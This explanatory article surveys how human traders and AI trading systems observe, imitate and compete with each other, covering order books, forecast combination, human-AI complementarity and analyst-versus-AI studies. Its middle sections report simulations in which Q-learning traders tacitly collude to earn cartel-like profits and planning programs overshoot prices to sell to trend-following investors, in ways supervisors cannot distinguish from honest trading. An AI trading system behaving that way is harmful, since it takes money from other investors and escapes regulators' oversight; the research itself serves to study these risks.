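# How human traders and AI trading systems observe, imitate and interpret each other

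## Traders, learning systems and what it means to work as a team

People and computer programs trade in the same financial markets, and in many firms they work on the same trades. Some of the programs follow fixed rules. Others are learning systems, whose designers fit their behaviour to data or rewards instead of specifying it directly. People and programs can gain from studying each other. A trader may watch how a program reacts to news, and a program may train on records of what skilled traders did. Much of the research, which comes from finance, computer science and psychology, is about whether a person and a system trade better together than either would alone, and how far anyone can work out a person's or program's reasons from their trades.

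### How an order becomes a trade

Traders buy and sell on an electronic exchange by sending orders. A limit order gives a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, while a market order trades immediately at the best available price. The exchange's matching engine is a program that compares each new order with those already waiting, which are listed by price in the order book. The bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, and the ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders.

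*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. A trader sends an order to buy 2,000 shares at no more than $24.08. Two sell orders for 500 shares each are waiting at $24.069, another 500 shares at $24.07, and 200 at $24.08. The engine matches the cheapest shares first, and the trader gets all 1,700. Each share trades at the waiting order's price, so the average is about $24.07. The other 300 shares join the book as a waiting buy order, which the trader can cancel until someone sells to it.

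When several orders are waiting at the same price, most exchanges fill the earliest first, according to the survey *Limit Order Books* (2010), and this encourages traders to show their orders early. Some exchanges instead divide each trade in proportion to the size of the waiting orders, so a trader can gain priority by posting more shares than she wants to trade. The size and timing of an order therefore reflect the exchange's rules as well as the trader's opinion of the asset. This makes it harder to infer motives from the order book, which shows prices and quantities but never traders' reasons and usually not their names.

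### Robots, reinforcement learning and language models

A trading robot places orders by following rules that a programmer wrote in full. One rule might be to buy 100 shares whenever the price falls 1% below its average for the past hour. Anyone who has the code can say why the robot bought.

Many learning systems in finance only make predictions, such as tomorrow's price, and leave the trading decisions to a person or another program. Reinforcement learning produces the decisions too. It trains a program by trial and error, making actions that earn more reward more likely. Suppose a fund wants to sell 10,000 shares within an hour. The designers describe each moment by the shares left, the time left and the state of the order book. They list the possible actions (sell nothing, sell 100, sell 500) and set a reward, such as the money received. The program then runs through the hour many thousands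 of times, usually in a simulated market.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the total reward that should follow from each action in each situation. If the estimate for selling 500 shares is 4 and a trial brings 10, the program moves the estimate partway, perhaps to 4.6. After enough trials, it takes the action with the highest estimate. The result is a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. No programmer wrote this policy, and in large systems it consists of millions of numbers in a neural network. Even the builders may be unable to explain why the system chose a given action, which is called opacity.

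A language-model trader is a large language model that receives market information, often as text, and chooses trades, usually stating its reasons in words. A fluent explanation does not prove that the stated reason produced the trade, even though it makes the model look easier to understand than a system of unlabelled numbers. Another difficulty is that a language model may choose different trades when shown the same market twice. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international body for market regulators, distinguishes systems that usually return the same output for the same input from newer ones that return a range of outputs.

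Regulators report the use of such systems more often than firms do. In IOSCO's 2024 surveys, 63% of 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies named algorithmic trading as a use of AI that they had seen or expected soon, while only 7.6% of 184 industry respondents listed algorithmic trading or market making among their own current or near-term uses. Both figures can be right, because a regulator can answer yes if just one firm uses AI this way, and IOSCO treats the results as indicative. Respondents also noted that complex models take time to compute, which makes them poorly suited to markets where the fastest trader gets the trade. They said that using generative AI to develop trading strategies was still being considered or tested.

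That survey is now two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since, but traders remain doubtful. In November 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected to stay in work for a while because agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) might go rogue and because human relationships are valuable. Traders know the work well, but they also have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs.

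### Ways of sharing the work

In the most cautious arrangement, the system advises and a person decides. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* described this arrangement in October 2026. The hedge fund Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but discourages them from leaving the investment thesis to it. Greg Bond, chief investment officer at Man Group, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff depend too heavily on what the AI produces. Advice from AI agents is attractive because they can analyse more investments, risks and portfolio choices than a manager has time for, as Mannix (2026) reports in *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*.

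In another arrangement, the system trades while a person supervises. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the asset manager Acadian, describes AI-driven execution under human oversight. Execution means placing the orders after someone has decided what to buy or sell. The supervisor intervenes mainly by overriding the system, which means changing, stopping or ignoring what it proposes or does. An override can help only if the supervisor notices the problem in time to act.

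A person may also manage a set of trading robots, choosing which ones run and stopping those that lose money. This takes a different skill, because the manager judges each robot's record and seldom looks at a single trade. Software can do part of this job too. IOSCO's respondents had seen AI help choose trading algorithms.

A human trader and an AI system may also be competitors who interact only through the order book. They share no goal, and one may profit from the other's mistakes. Each can still learn from the other's orders and has a reason to hide its own intentions.

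Real firms mix these arrangements. In a 2026 review of AI in finance, Kou et al. break a financial decision into steps, including gathering information, predicting, recommending, approving, executing and monitoring. They argue that the important question has moved from how well a model performs to who holds authority and responsibility at each step. A firm that advertises "human oversight" may have a person at the approval step, or only at the monitoring step, after the orders have gone out.

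### Observing, imitating and interpreting

Suppose a seller in the Microsoft order book offers 500 shares at $24.07. Each time a buyer takes them, another 500 appear at the same price within a second. A trader who writes down the times, prices and sizes is observing what the seller does, but she has not yet made any claim about why.

Imitating means acting as the other would act in the same situation. A program could learn from the record to post 500 shares whenever the last 500 have traded. Behavioural cloning does this by training a system to predict and repeat what an expert did in each recorded situation. The system can copy the expert accurately even if nobody knows what the orders were for.

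Interpreting a trade means working out the reason for it. The seller may be a fund that wants to sell 50,000 shares and shows only a few at a time to avoid pushing the price down. It may instead be a market maker, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Both explanations fit the trades so far, but the fund will stop when it has sold its shares, while the market maker will soon want to buy some back. A program that had merely copied the fund would go on selling after the fund had finished. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for interpreting observed actions by estimating the reward that the actor seems to pursue.

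Sorting traders into types falls between observing and interpreting them. *Learning to Classify and Imitate Trading Agents in Continuous Double Auction Markets* (2021) covers both this task and imitation. An observer who knows that a trader is a market maker knows roughly what to expect from it, but not why it raised its price at a particular moment.

### When a team is better than its best member

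Complementarity means that a person and a system do better together than either does alone. Many writers call it synergy. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) require the final decision to be right more often than the person's own judgement and more often than the machine's. If only the first condition holds, the result is human augmentation, where the person improves with the system's help but the system would have done better alone.

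A made-up example shows how a few decisions can determine whether a team beats both its members or does worse than the system alone. A trader and a system each predict, on 100 days, whether a share will rise. The system is right on 60 days and the trader on 55. Both are right on 40 days and both are wrong on 25. They disagree on the other 35, when the system is right on 20 and the trader on 15. The trader makes the final call and follows any shared prediction, so only those 35 days can change the result. Suppose she overrides the system on 10 of the 15 days when she is right and on 8 of the 20 when she is wrong. The team is then right on 62 days, more than either member alone. If she instead overrides it on 12 of those 20 days, the team is right on only 58. That is three more than she would get alone but two fewer than the system would, so the firm would have done better to use the system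 without her.

Campagner and colleagues derive the same requirement in general form. Synergy depends on whether each side can identify and correct the other's errors, and average accuracy alone cannot show this.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, note that many experiments test only the weaker condition, comparing the team with people working alone but not with the AI alone. According to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), earlier reports that AI explanations improve teams came from settings where the AI alone beat both the person and the team. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that across 106 experiments in many fields, teams did better on average than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

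Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to partners who may have different information or may process the same information differently. In one of their experiments, an AI model estimated house prices from tables of data, while the human participants could also see a photograph. The trading equivalent is a private signal, which is information about an asset's value that one trader has and others lack. For example, a trader might learn from a supplier that a factory has closed, which the price history would not show.

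### How different the errors must be

Forecasting theory quantifies how much the members of a team need to differ. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the combination could have a lower mean-square error than either set. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* apply the idea to a company with one sales forecast from a statistical model and another from its regional managers, a situation close to that of a trading desk.

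Take a human forecast with typical error h and a machine forecast with typical error m. (Typical error here means the standard deviation of the errors.) Both are unbiased, so their errors average out to zero. The correlation r measures how far the errors move together: at 0 they are unrelated, and at 1 they rise and fall in step. The combined forecast gives weight w to the human and 1 − w to the machine. Its squared error is, on average,

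w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·m

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the human:

w = (m² − r·h·m) / (h² + m² − 2r·h·m)

Let the human be the weaker forecaster, with h = 12 and m = 10, and let r = 0.5. The best weight on the human is 40/124, or about 0.32, and the combined error is about 9.3. The machine alone has an error of 10, so the worse forecaster has improved the better one. The gain shrinks as the correlation rises:

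| Correlation r | Best weight on the human | Error with the best weight | Error with the weight for r = 0 (0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

When r equals m/h, here about 0.83, the human forecast adds nothing. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves the general rule that a mixture with positive weights on both forecasts beats each of them only if r is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. Above that point the formula gives the human a negative weight, which moves the combined forecast from the machine's forecast away from the human's. This can reduce error in theory, but few people would call it teamwork. A less accurate partner helps only if its errors differ enough from the stronger partner's, and they must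 differ more as the accuracy gap grows. If the machine's error dropped to 6, for example, the limit on r would fall to 0.5.

The formula minimises squared forecast error, under the assumptions that *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) sets out, but a trader's profit also depends on the price she gets and on what others already know. The correlation is also hard to measure. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes extensive tests in which mixtures that ignored correlation did better than mixtures that tried to estimate it. The last column of the table suggests why ignoring correlation often works, since doing so adds almost no error at r = 0.5. When r is above about 0.71, however, it makes the team's forecast less accurate than the machine's alone.

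People who combine forecasts in their heads may take the same shortcut without knowing it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies this mistake, known as correlation neglect. For example, a trader reads an earnings report and turns optimistic, then becomes more confident when she sees that the AI system is optimistic too. If the system drew on the same report, she has counted one piece of evidence twice. In the paper's model, the benefit of AI help equals the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly.

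The penalty can be the larger of the two. If the errors in the example are swapped, so that the human's is 10 and the machine's is 12, and the correlation is 0.9, a trader who treats the forecasts as independent ends up with an error of about 10.5, worse than her own 10. Amin and colleagues find that when the two sides' information overlaps moderately, a weak system harms the person, a stronger one makes a complementary team possible, and an even stronger one does best alone. When the overlap is high, a complementary team is never possible. These results assume that people do not get better at using the system's advice. If a trader learned to discount information that she and the system both had, the team would stay worthwhile for longer.

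## Theory and simulation of traders who see each other only through prices

Competitors in a market see only a price, whereas a trader who combines her forecast with a machine's can see the machine's forecast. The price mixes everyone's orders together, including orders from people who know nothing about the asset. Economists have long modelled what traders can learn about each other from prices, and some newer models include learning systems.

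Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Limits of AI Trading* when such systems earn more than the people they trade against. They answer with theorems about a very simple market, so readers can check exactly which assumption produces each result.

### People with signals, programs with prices

One asset trades every period. Its value v comes from a bell curve with mean zero and spread (standard deviation) σv, and each period brings a new, unrelated value. A trader who buys x units at price p earns

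π = (v − p)x − (γ/2)x²

The second term is a trading cost, which grows with the square of the order and stops anyone from buying without limit. If the value is 2, the price is 1 and γ is 1, an order for one unit earns 0.5 and an order for two units earns nothing. The best order is the expected gap between value and price, divided by γ. Noise traders also buy or sell a random amount, with spread σz, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

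Every human trader receives a private signal, equal to the value plus a personal error with spread σM. Some, called cursed investors, use their own signal correctly but never use the price to infer anything about other people's signals. The rest reason strategically, to different depths. A level-1 trader assumes that all other strategic humans ignore the information in prices, a level-2 trader assumes that they are level 1, and so on. A trader at the limit, level ∞, is fully rational.

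The AI traders have no signal and no theory of how the market works. Each one picks from a menu of schedules of the form x = μ − βp, which fix how much to buy at every possible price. It learns by Q-learning, updating its estimate for the schedule it has just used:

new Q(x) = (1 − α) · old Q(x) + α · [π + ρ · (highest Q on the menu)]

Here α, which shrinks over time, is the weight on the latest result, and ρ is the weight on future profit. The program chooses each schedule with a probability proportional to exp(Q/κ). When κ is 1, it chooses a schedule about 2.7 times as often as one whose estimate is one point lower. When κ is 10, the ratio is only 1.1, so the program experiments more.

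The AI traders start with different estimates and settings, but on average they all end up with the schedule that a fully rational trader without a signal would choose. Dou and colleagues call this algorithmic herding. It happens because the programs all learn from the same prices, and there is one best response to those prices. No program in the model can see another, so they cannot be copying each other, although an observer who saw them trading alike might suspect it.

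The theorem requires the weight α to fall slowly enough for learning to continue but fast enough for random errors to die out. The AI crowd's influence on rewards must also be weak, with 4θ/κ below 1, where θ measures how strongly a schedule's expected reward depends on what the other programs do. The programs therefore have to keep experimenting, and only their average behaviour settles down.

### Who earns more, and why

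Putting the best order into the profit function gives a simple result. A trader's expected profit is

(M − F) / 2γ

where M is the average squared gap between value and price, which is the same for everyone, and F is the trader's own average squared forecast error. Ranking traders by profit is therefore the same as ranking them by forecast accuracy.

Accuracy depends on information, which the model measures as precision (one divided by the squared spread). Write τv for what everyone knows in advance, τM for the private signal and I for the information in the price. The squared forecast errors are then:

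- 1/(τv + τM) for humans who ignore prices
- 1/(τv + I) for AI traders
- 1/(τv + τM + I) for fully rational humans

The first main theorem is that fully rational humans always earn more than the AI traders, because they know everything the AI traders know and also have a signal.

Humans who ignore prices beat the AI traders whenever one private signal is more precise than the price. The price has an advantage, since it pools many people's signals and their personal errors cancel out. Noise trading blurs it, however. If ψ is the total measure (in effect, the number) of humans, the price can be more precise than a signal only if

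ψ · √τM / (γ(τv + τM)) > σz

The left side is largest when the signal error equals the spread of the asset's value, where it reaches ψσv/(2γ). If noise trading exceeds this level, humans who ignore prices win regardless of the quality of their signals. In Dou and colleagues' example, humans have measure 0.6, including 0.3 who ignore prices, and AI traders have measure 0.4. The trading cost and the value spread are both 1, so the threshold is 0.6/2, or 0.3.

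Replacing ψ with the measure of price-ignoring humans alone gives a second threshold of 0.15. Below it, the AI traders beat these humans if signal quality is in a middle range. The second threshold excludes strategic humans because they rely less on their own signals when the price is already informative, and so add less new information to it. Price-ignoring humans trade on their signals however informative the price is.

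Solving the model with these values and a signal error of 1 shows how the ranking changes:

| Trader | Squared forecast error, noise 0.1 | Expected profit, noise 0.1 | Squared forecast error, noise 0.5 | Expected profit, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human who ignores prices | 0.50 | −0.146 | 0.50 | 0.197 |
| AI trader | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 0.066 |
| Fully rational human | 0.17 | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.231 |

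In the quiet market, the AI traders barely break even, and they beat the price-ignoring humans mainly because those humans lose money. The AI traders earn far more in the noisy market, where the noise traders lose more to everyone else, but the price-ignoring humans earn three times as much as the AI traders there.

The AI advantage disappears at both ends of the range of signal quality. People with very good signals don't need the price, and when signals are very bad, so little information reaches the price that the AI traders can't learn from it. The range in between, which Dou and colleagues call a "narrow window", is narrow only when there is a fair amount of noise. At noise of 0.1, it runs from a signal error of about 0.23 to one of about 5.7, or from an excellent signal to a nearly worthless one. The window closes at noise of about 0.25, between the two thresholds. Measurements of real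 markets would be needed to tell whether they resemble the quiet case or the noisy one.

As the measure of AI traders grows, each one's profit falls towards zero. In the quiet market, a single AI trader among the humans would earn 0.011. Each earns 0.004 at the example's measure of 0.4, and 0.0002 at a measure of 4. No single AI trader moves the price, but together they push it towards their shared forecast and narrow the gap between price and forecast that they profit from.

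The AI traders' skill also depends on the people they trained with. Humans who ignore prices trade heavily on their own signals, so a high price in their market is strong evidence of a high value. An AI trader trained in such a market and then moved to one full of strategic humans treats prices as stronger evidence of value than they are. In the paper's example, AI traders do better against rational opponents if they trained with more sophisticated partners.

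### If the AI traders can read

The theorem about fully rational humans depends on the AI traders having no signal or a weaker one than people have. This assumption fits a program that sees only prices reasonably well, but poorly fits a language-model trader that reads company filings and news. If an AI trader also had a signal, with precision τA, its squared forecast error would fall to 1/(τv + τA + I). The fully rational human would then win only if τM were larger than τA, and reasoning more deeply about other traders would not make up for a worse signal.

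Two of the model's four economists have defined private signals differently elsewhere. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) count predictions that language models extract from public data as private signals, since most investors cannot produce them. By that definition, many AI traders already have private signals.

The newer model can be defended on the grounds that it is designed to isolate what a program can learn from prices alone. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the model's premise: people have sources of information that algorithms lack, while algorithms are better at learning from prices. A program may well have no access to a conversation with a client, for example. The theorem assumes how much such information is worth compared with fast and thorough reading of everything public, but this will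 differ from one asset to another.

People whose errors are independent of the AI traders' errors would keep some advantage even if the AI traders read well, just as forecasts with independent errors are useful to combine. If thousands of AI traders used the same language model and it misread a filing, the price would reflect the mistake. A person with an equally good, independent signal would then probably earn more than another copy of the model.

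### Profits of a cartel without an agreement

Each AI trader in that model is too small to affect the others. Dou, Goldstein and Ji instead study a few large speculators who know the asset's value exactly. Their market has two of these speculators, a noise trader, and a group of investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing total orders, without knowing who sent them.

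When the asset is worth more than usual, both speculators want to buy, but each one's buying raises the price for the other. A cartel would buy less and earn more. The paper measures how close the speculators come to this with an index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the simulations, two separate Q-learning programs replace the speculators. Each receives the last price, the last value and the current value, and chooses among 15 order sizes. They cannot send each other messages, and each updates its estimates only from its own profit. In the quiet version of the market, the index reached about 0.75. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level, compared with roughly 13% for a perfect cartel.

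The programs reach this result by learning to react to prices. Early on, when both choose mostly at random, large orders seem most profitable. As they choose less randomly, both send large orders, the price moves sharply with the asset's value and profits fall. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that small orders earn more after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Once both send small orders, the price keeps moving moderately, so they continue to send small orders. After a sharp price move, large orders are still the best choice, and both programs return to them for a while. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. The return to large orders punishes excessive trading, although neither program has any representation of a rival.

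Two tests support this account. In the first, the researchers added an unexpected noise order to the trained market. A tiny order brought no reaction on average, but larger ones, from 2.5% to 15% of a speculator's usual order, all led to a similar burst of aggressive trading, which mostly faded after two periods. In the second, the researchers hid the last price from the programs, and the index fell to zero.

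Price triggers need a very quiet market, though. The speculators' orders in this set-up average roughly 100 units, and the noise in the quiet version has a spread of 0.1, about a thousandth of a typical order. Price triggers dominate only while noise stays below about 3% of a typical order. Above this level, the price no longer reliably shows what the other speculator did.

With much more noise, profits rise above the competitive level for a different reason, a shared learning bias. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 8, but the large order's results vary widely. If a run of bad luck lowers a program's estimate for the large order to 5, the program stops choosing it, so the estimate stays at 5. If good luck had raised the estimate to 15, the program would have kept placing large orders and soon corrected the mistake. Only the errors caused by bad luck persist,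 so the programs drift towards small orders. Because both trade less, both earn more than they would under competition. The paper calls this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of price triggers.

The speculators earned about 54 each per period in both versions. In the quiet market, the investors who ignored news lost about 108, which went to the speculators. In the noisy market, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. In both markets, the price reflected the asset's value less well than it would have under competition.

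### Why the trades do not reveal intent

Suppose a supervisor notices that two funds regularly buy 80 shares when she would expect competing funds to buy 100. Price triggers or the learning bias could explain the smaller orders, but so could cautious managers or weaker information than she assumes.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji told the two mechanisms apart by forcing one program to trade more for a single period and watching the other. In the quiet market, both programs traded aggressively in the next period. In the noisy market, the second program did not react, although the deviation had cost it money. A supervisor cannot force a fund to deviate. She can look for bursts of aggressive trading after sharp price moves, but ordinary competitors also trade heavily when prices jump. Reading the programs' code would not help much either, since it contains no instruction to cooperate.

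For this reason the paper defines collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and if each could make a short-term gain, at the others' expense, by trading differently. The definition is useful for economics, but it also covers programs that are merely bad at learning, and some researchers would not call that collusion. According to Goldstein, legal authorities look for communication or intent because people find it hard to collude without them, but this test would miss learning systems that reach the same outcome by trial and error.

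Besides holding back, programs that plan ahead might exploit investors who buy because prices are rising. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), also by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, adds such investors. In the simulations that Goldstein describes, the programs react to good news by buying together until the price overshoots, then sell to the investors who followed. To a supervisor, this would look like an honest fund buying after good news and selling at a high price.

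How likely any of this is outside a simulation depends partly on how long the programs take to settle. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second during normal exchange hours, that would take from more than three years to more than 8,000. The researchers reply that firms train such systems in simulated markets before using them. Firms do, but a firm's simulator does not contain its rival's actual program, whereas the two programs in the study learned by trading with each other from the beginning.

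A further objection to the learning bias is that if a rival is too cautious because it learned badly, a firm with a better algorithm can take its profits. In a March 2025 draft, Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested this by letting the programs choose how carefully they learned. Often all the programs settled on cruder learning, even though one could have gained by improving alone. In a real firm, however, engineers choose the algorithm, and part of their job is to find such mistakes. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also note that firms building on the same underlying models may arrive at similar strategies without planning to, which would make either mechanism more likely.

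### Learning while others are learning

Q-learning tables offer only a few order sizes, while real portfolios can change by any amount. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, instead use deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network that turns market data directly into the share of wealth to invest. To make the market more realistic, they estimate how investors respond to company characteristics from the holdings that large US investors reported between 1982 and 2021, and then simulate ten stocks, including IBM and Coca-Cola. By these estimates, the price rises by about 2.7% when the AI traders buy 1% of the shares the other investors hold, so each program changes the market it is learning from.

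The programs are compared with imaginary traders who know exactly how the market works. The programs cannot use price triggers, because they cannot see anything that depends on past trades. Any shortfall against these traders must therefore come from how the programs learn.

The programs get the direction of most decisions right. They buy more when public information points to higher returns and invest a smaller share of their wealth when they are large enough to move the price. But they get the amounts wrong, and the errors grow as more programs take part or as the programs control more money. They cut back too little when they are large and expand too much when they have more competitors.

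The paper calls the cause a learning externality. Suppose program A buys a share for good reasons just as program B tries out a large purchase at random. B's order pushes up the price A pays, so A earns a poor return. Because A cannot see that B was experimenting, it lowers its estimate of the decision's value, even though the decision was sensible. Every program needs to experiment to learn, but its experiments make learning harder for the others.

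Random rewards cause both this problem and the learning bias in the collusion study, but they made programs too cautious in that study and too responsive to competition in this one. The effect of learning errors on a market therefore depends on the algorithm and the set-up, and it would be unwise to predict it for a real market from either paper alone.

Gufler and colleagues conclude that back-tests, in which a firm runs a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned, may overstate both a system's profits and its benefit to the market. Past prices do not react to the new strategy, and they do not reflect the experiments of rivals that will be learning at the same time.

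### Changing the market instead of the trader

If a trader's results depend heavily on the market around it, one response is to redesign the market. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, argue that a market's payment rules are the reward that learning systems learn from, so researchers should design those rules as carefully as they design the traders. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance and tested the idea in a simulation.

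Participants in the simulated market trade contracts on questions such as whether an organisation will release a dataset within 12 days. Strong AI agents trade for ten participants and weak ones for another ten. Ten more are slow traders, who have private signals but act in only 30% of the trading steps. A fixed budget pays for gathering evidence, for a market maker and for checking how each contract should pay out. The researchers score a market by how much its final prices improve on the initial forecasts, with a penalty for every contract that pays out wrongly.

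Tuning each part of the market for its own goal gave an average score of 2.62. Tuning all the parts together for the overall score gave 4.69, which is 79% higher, and joint tuning did better in 37 of 40 simulated worlds. Nearly all of this gain came from replacing continuous trading, in which the AI agents always act before the slow traders, with batch clearing, in which the market collects orders and fills them together at a single price. With continuous trading, the jointly tuned market scored only 2.53, slightly less than the separately tuned one. The comparison assumes that an exchange would choose continuous trading on its own because it brings more volume. If real exchanges would adopt batch clearing anyway, most of the 79% gain disappears.

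Batch clearing also changed the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2. It had no effect in markets without slow traders, so the best rule depended on who was trading. The researchers had expected most of the benefit to come from better evidence reducing the need to check payouts, but they report that this prediction failed.

They then had two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku 4.5, read invented news items and estimate the probabilities. Batch clearing still raised the market's score in all six worlds tested. The slow traders had appeared to benefit greatly from it when the AI traders were stylised agents, but now they did slightly worse with it, by 0.83. The models' estimates were more moderate than those of the stylised agents, so the AI traders no longer got far ahead of the slow traders, who had less to gain from protection.

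The difference in earnings between agents also depended on how the market paid for evidence. When it paid only for new evidence, participants whose agent was Sonnet earned 12.5 more per round than those with Haiku. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the difference shrank to 2.9, with a margin of error of 3.9. A firm comparing the same two systems could therefore reach different conclusions in markets with different payment rules.

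### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein argues that experiments on AI traders avoid a weakness of experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory than at work. A program has no information about whether it is in a simulation, so its behaviour should carry over to real markets. This is reasonable for a simple Q-learning program with fixed settings. But its behaviour may still not carry over if the simulated market differs from the real one, since the results above change with the amount of noise, the trading rule and the number of other learners. The argument is weaker still for language models, which may detect a test from the text they receive.

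These models also represent people as equations. A cursed investor, for example, ignores what prices reveal but always uses her own signal perfectly. Real traders misjudge their own information too, and they get tired or lose their nerve, so only experiments with real people can show how they respond to learning systems. The models leave out teamwork as well. Humans and programs compete, or a program trades for someone who has handed over the decision, but nobody reads a system's forecast, questions it and overrides it. A theorem that rational humans out-earn AI traders therefore doesn't show whether a human and an AI system would do better together.

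Researchers could in principle use market records to measure how common any of these patterns are, but they would need to know which orders came from learning systems and which algorithms those systems used. Goldstein notes that no such data are available.

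## Forecast records, fund results and live contests

Forecasts are easier to trace to their makers than orders are. Stock analysts, who research companies for brokerage firms, publish dated predictions under their own names. A researcher can have a program make a forecast for the same share on the same day and check later which forecast came closer.

### An AI analyst against human analysts

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built such a program and compared it with human analysts over the years 2001 to 2018. Their "AI analyst" predicts a share's return over the next 12 months. It uses figures on the company, its industry and the economy, plus text from company filings, news and social media, according to *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), a summary from Maryland Smith, Cao's business school. The researchers left out analysts'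 forecasts so that the program could not use them in its own predictions.

According to a 2021 draft by Cao and colleagues, the program combines five machine-learning methods: two that resemble ordinary regression, two that build many decision trees, and a neural network designed for data that unfold over time. It trained only on the five years before each forecast year. For 2010, for example, it used data from 2005 to 2009, so it never trained on prices from after the date of its forecast.

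The AI came closer than the human analyst in 54.5% of cases, and the human came closer in 45.5%. Part of this gap could reflect bias, since analysts have commercial and psychological reasons to be too optimistic. According to Maryland Smith, correcting the human forecasts for bias raised the human share to 46.5%. The investment firm Alpha Architect reports in its summary of the paper that the AI still won 54.5% after the correction. By either account, bias explains little of the AI's lead.

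The share of wins shows how often each side was closer, but not by how much. If the AI misses by 9 percentage points, an analyst who misses by 10 loses the comparison, and so does one who misses by 60. According to the 2021 draft, the researchers kept improving the program until they were confident that it could beat analysts as a group. They wanted a strong opponent, so its overall win is less informative than where it won and lost.

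People beat the AI more often on companies with many intangible assets, such as research or an unusually good team, and on companies in financial distress. Distress is rare, so a program has few past cases to learn from, and the value of a research team hardly appears in a company's accounts. People also did better with small companies, thinly traded shares and industries where competition was changing fast. The AI had the advantage when there was a lot of clear public information.

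It is less clear whether the analysts judged these companies better or knew more about them. Cao and colleagues assume that analysts have no important non-public information, because US rules generally forbid companies to disclose it selectively. But analysts talk to managers, suppliers and customers, and may pick up many small facts that the rules allow. If so, part of their advantage comes from private information.

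### Adding the analysts' forecasts

The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the program's inputs and retrained it. The new version, "man + machine", beat the AI-only version in 54.8% of forecasts, as Alpha Architect reports. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and about 40% of the AI-only version's. The 40% figure is the better measure of what the analysts contributed, because the AI-only version may already have avoided many of their worst errors.

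This is complementarity, at least when measured by how often each forecast wins, but the program combined the forecasts statistically, and no analyst saw the AI's forecast. The program set the weight on each analyst's number, as the combination formula does for two forecasts, except that it could vary the weight from one company to another. The result shows that analysts' forecasts contain information that the AI lacked. An analyst who saw the AI's forecast might do worse than the combination by rejecting good advice, or better if a surprising forecast made her look again at a company.

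In the 2021 draft, analysts working alone were at a disadvantage when there was a lot of public information about a company, but adding their forecasts to the AI helped just as much for those companies as for others. Analysts at large brokerages were more likely to beat the AI on their own, but those at small brokerages added about as much to its forecasts.

Another test comes closer to measuring how people work with a tool. Alternative data is information that outsiders collect about a company, such as satellite photographs of a retailer's car parks. Someone has to process the photographs with machine learning before an analyst can use them. Databases of this kind covered some companies earlier than others, so Cao and colleagues compared how analysts' results changed at companies that gained coverage and at those not yet covered. In a made-up example, analysts beat the AI on 45% of forecasts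 for a group of retailers before the photographs arrived and on 49% afterwards. If their share at companies without photographs rose from 45% to 46% over the same period, the estimated effect of the photographs is three percentage points.

Analysts improved relative to the AI-only program, mainly at brokerages that had been hiring people with AI skills. But nobody observed whether a particular analyst used the data. The AI-only program did not receive it, so the analysts may have improved simply because they had new information that the program lacked. Brokerages that hire AI specialists may also be better in other ways, such as paying for more data of every kind.

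### Analysts and funds since language models

The data in that study stop in 2018, before a language model could read a company's annual report and discuss it. Newer research supports the finding that people have useful information that is missing from public data. *The Human Edge Beyond Algorithms* (Ye, 2025) compares analysts' earnings forecasts with those of a program trained on public data, across more than 200 economic shocks in 47 countries. Ye splits the difference between the two into bias, noise and soft information (context and non-public insight). Soft information significantly improved the human forecasts, much as the results for distressed companies suggest it would.

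In a later draft, Ye reports that analysts benefit more than algorithms when the information available about companies improves. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that plentiful public information favours the machine. It is more consistent with their alternative-data test, in which analysts gained ground after new data arrived. Both results can hold if machines are better at using a large stock of existing information but people benefit more when that information improves. However, Ye's program could not receive soft information, and a language model might get some of it from transcripts of conversations with managers.

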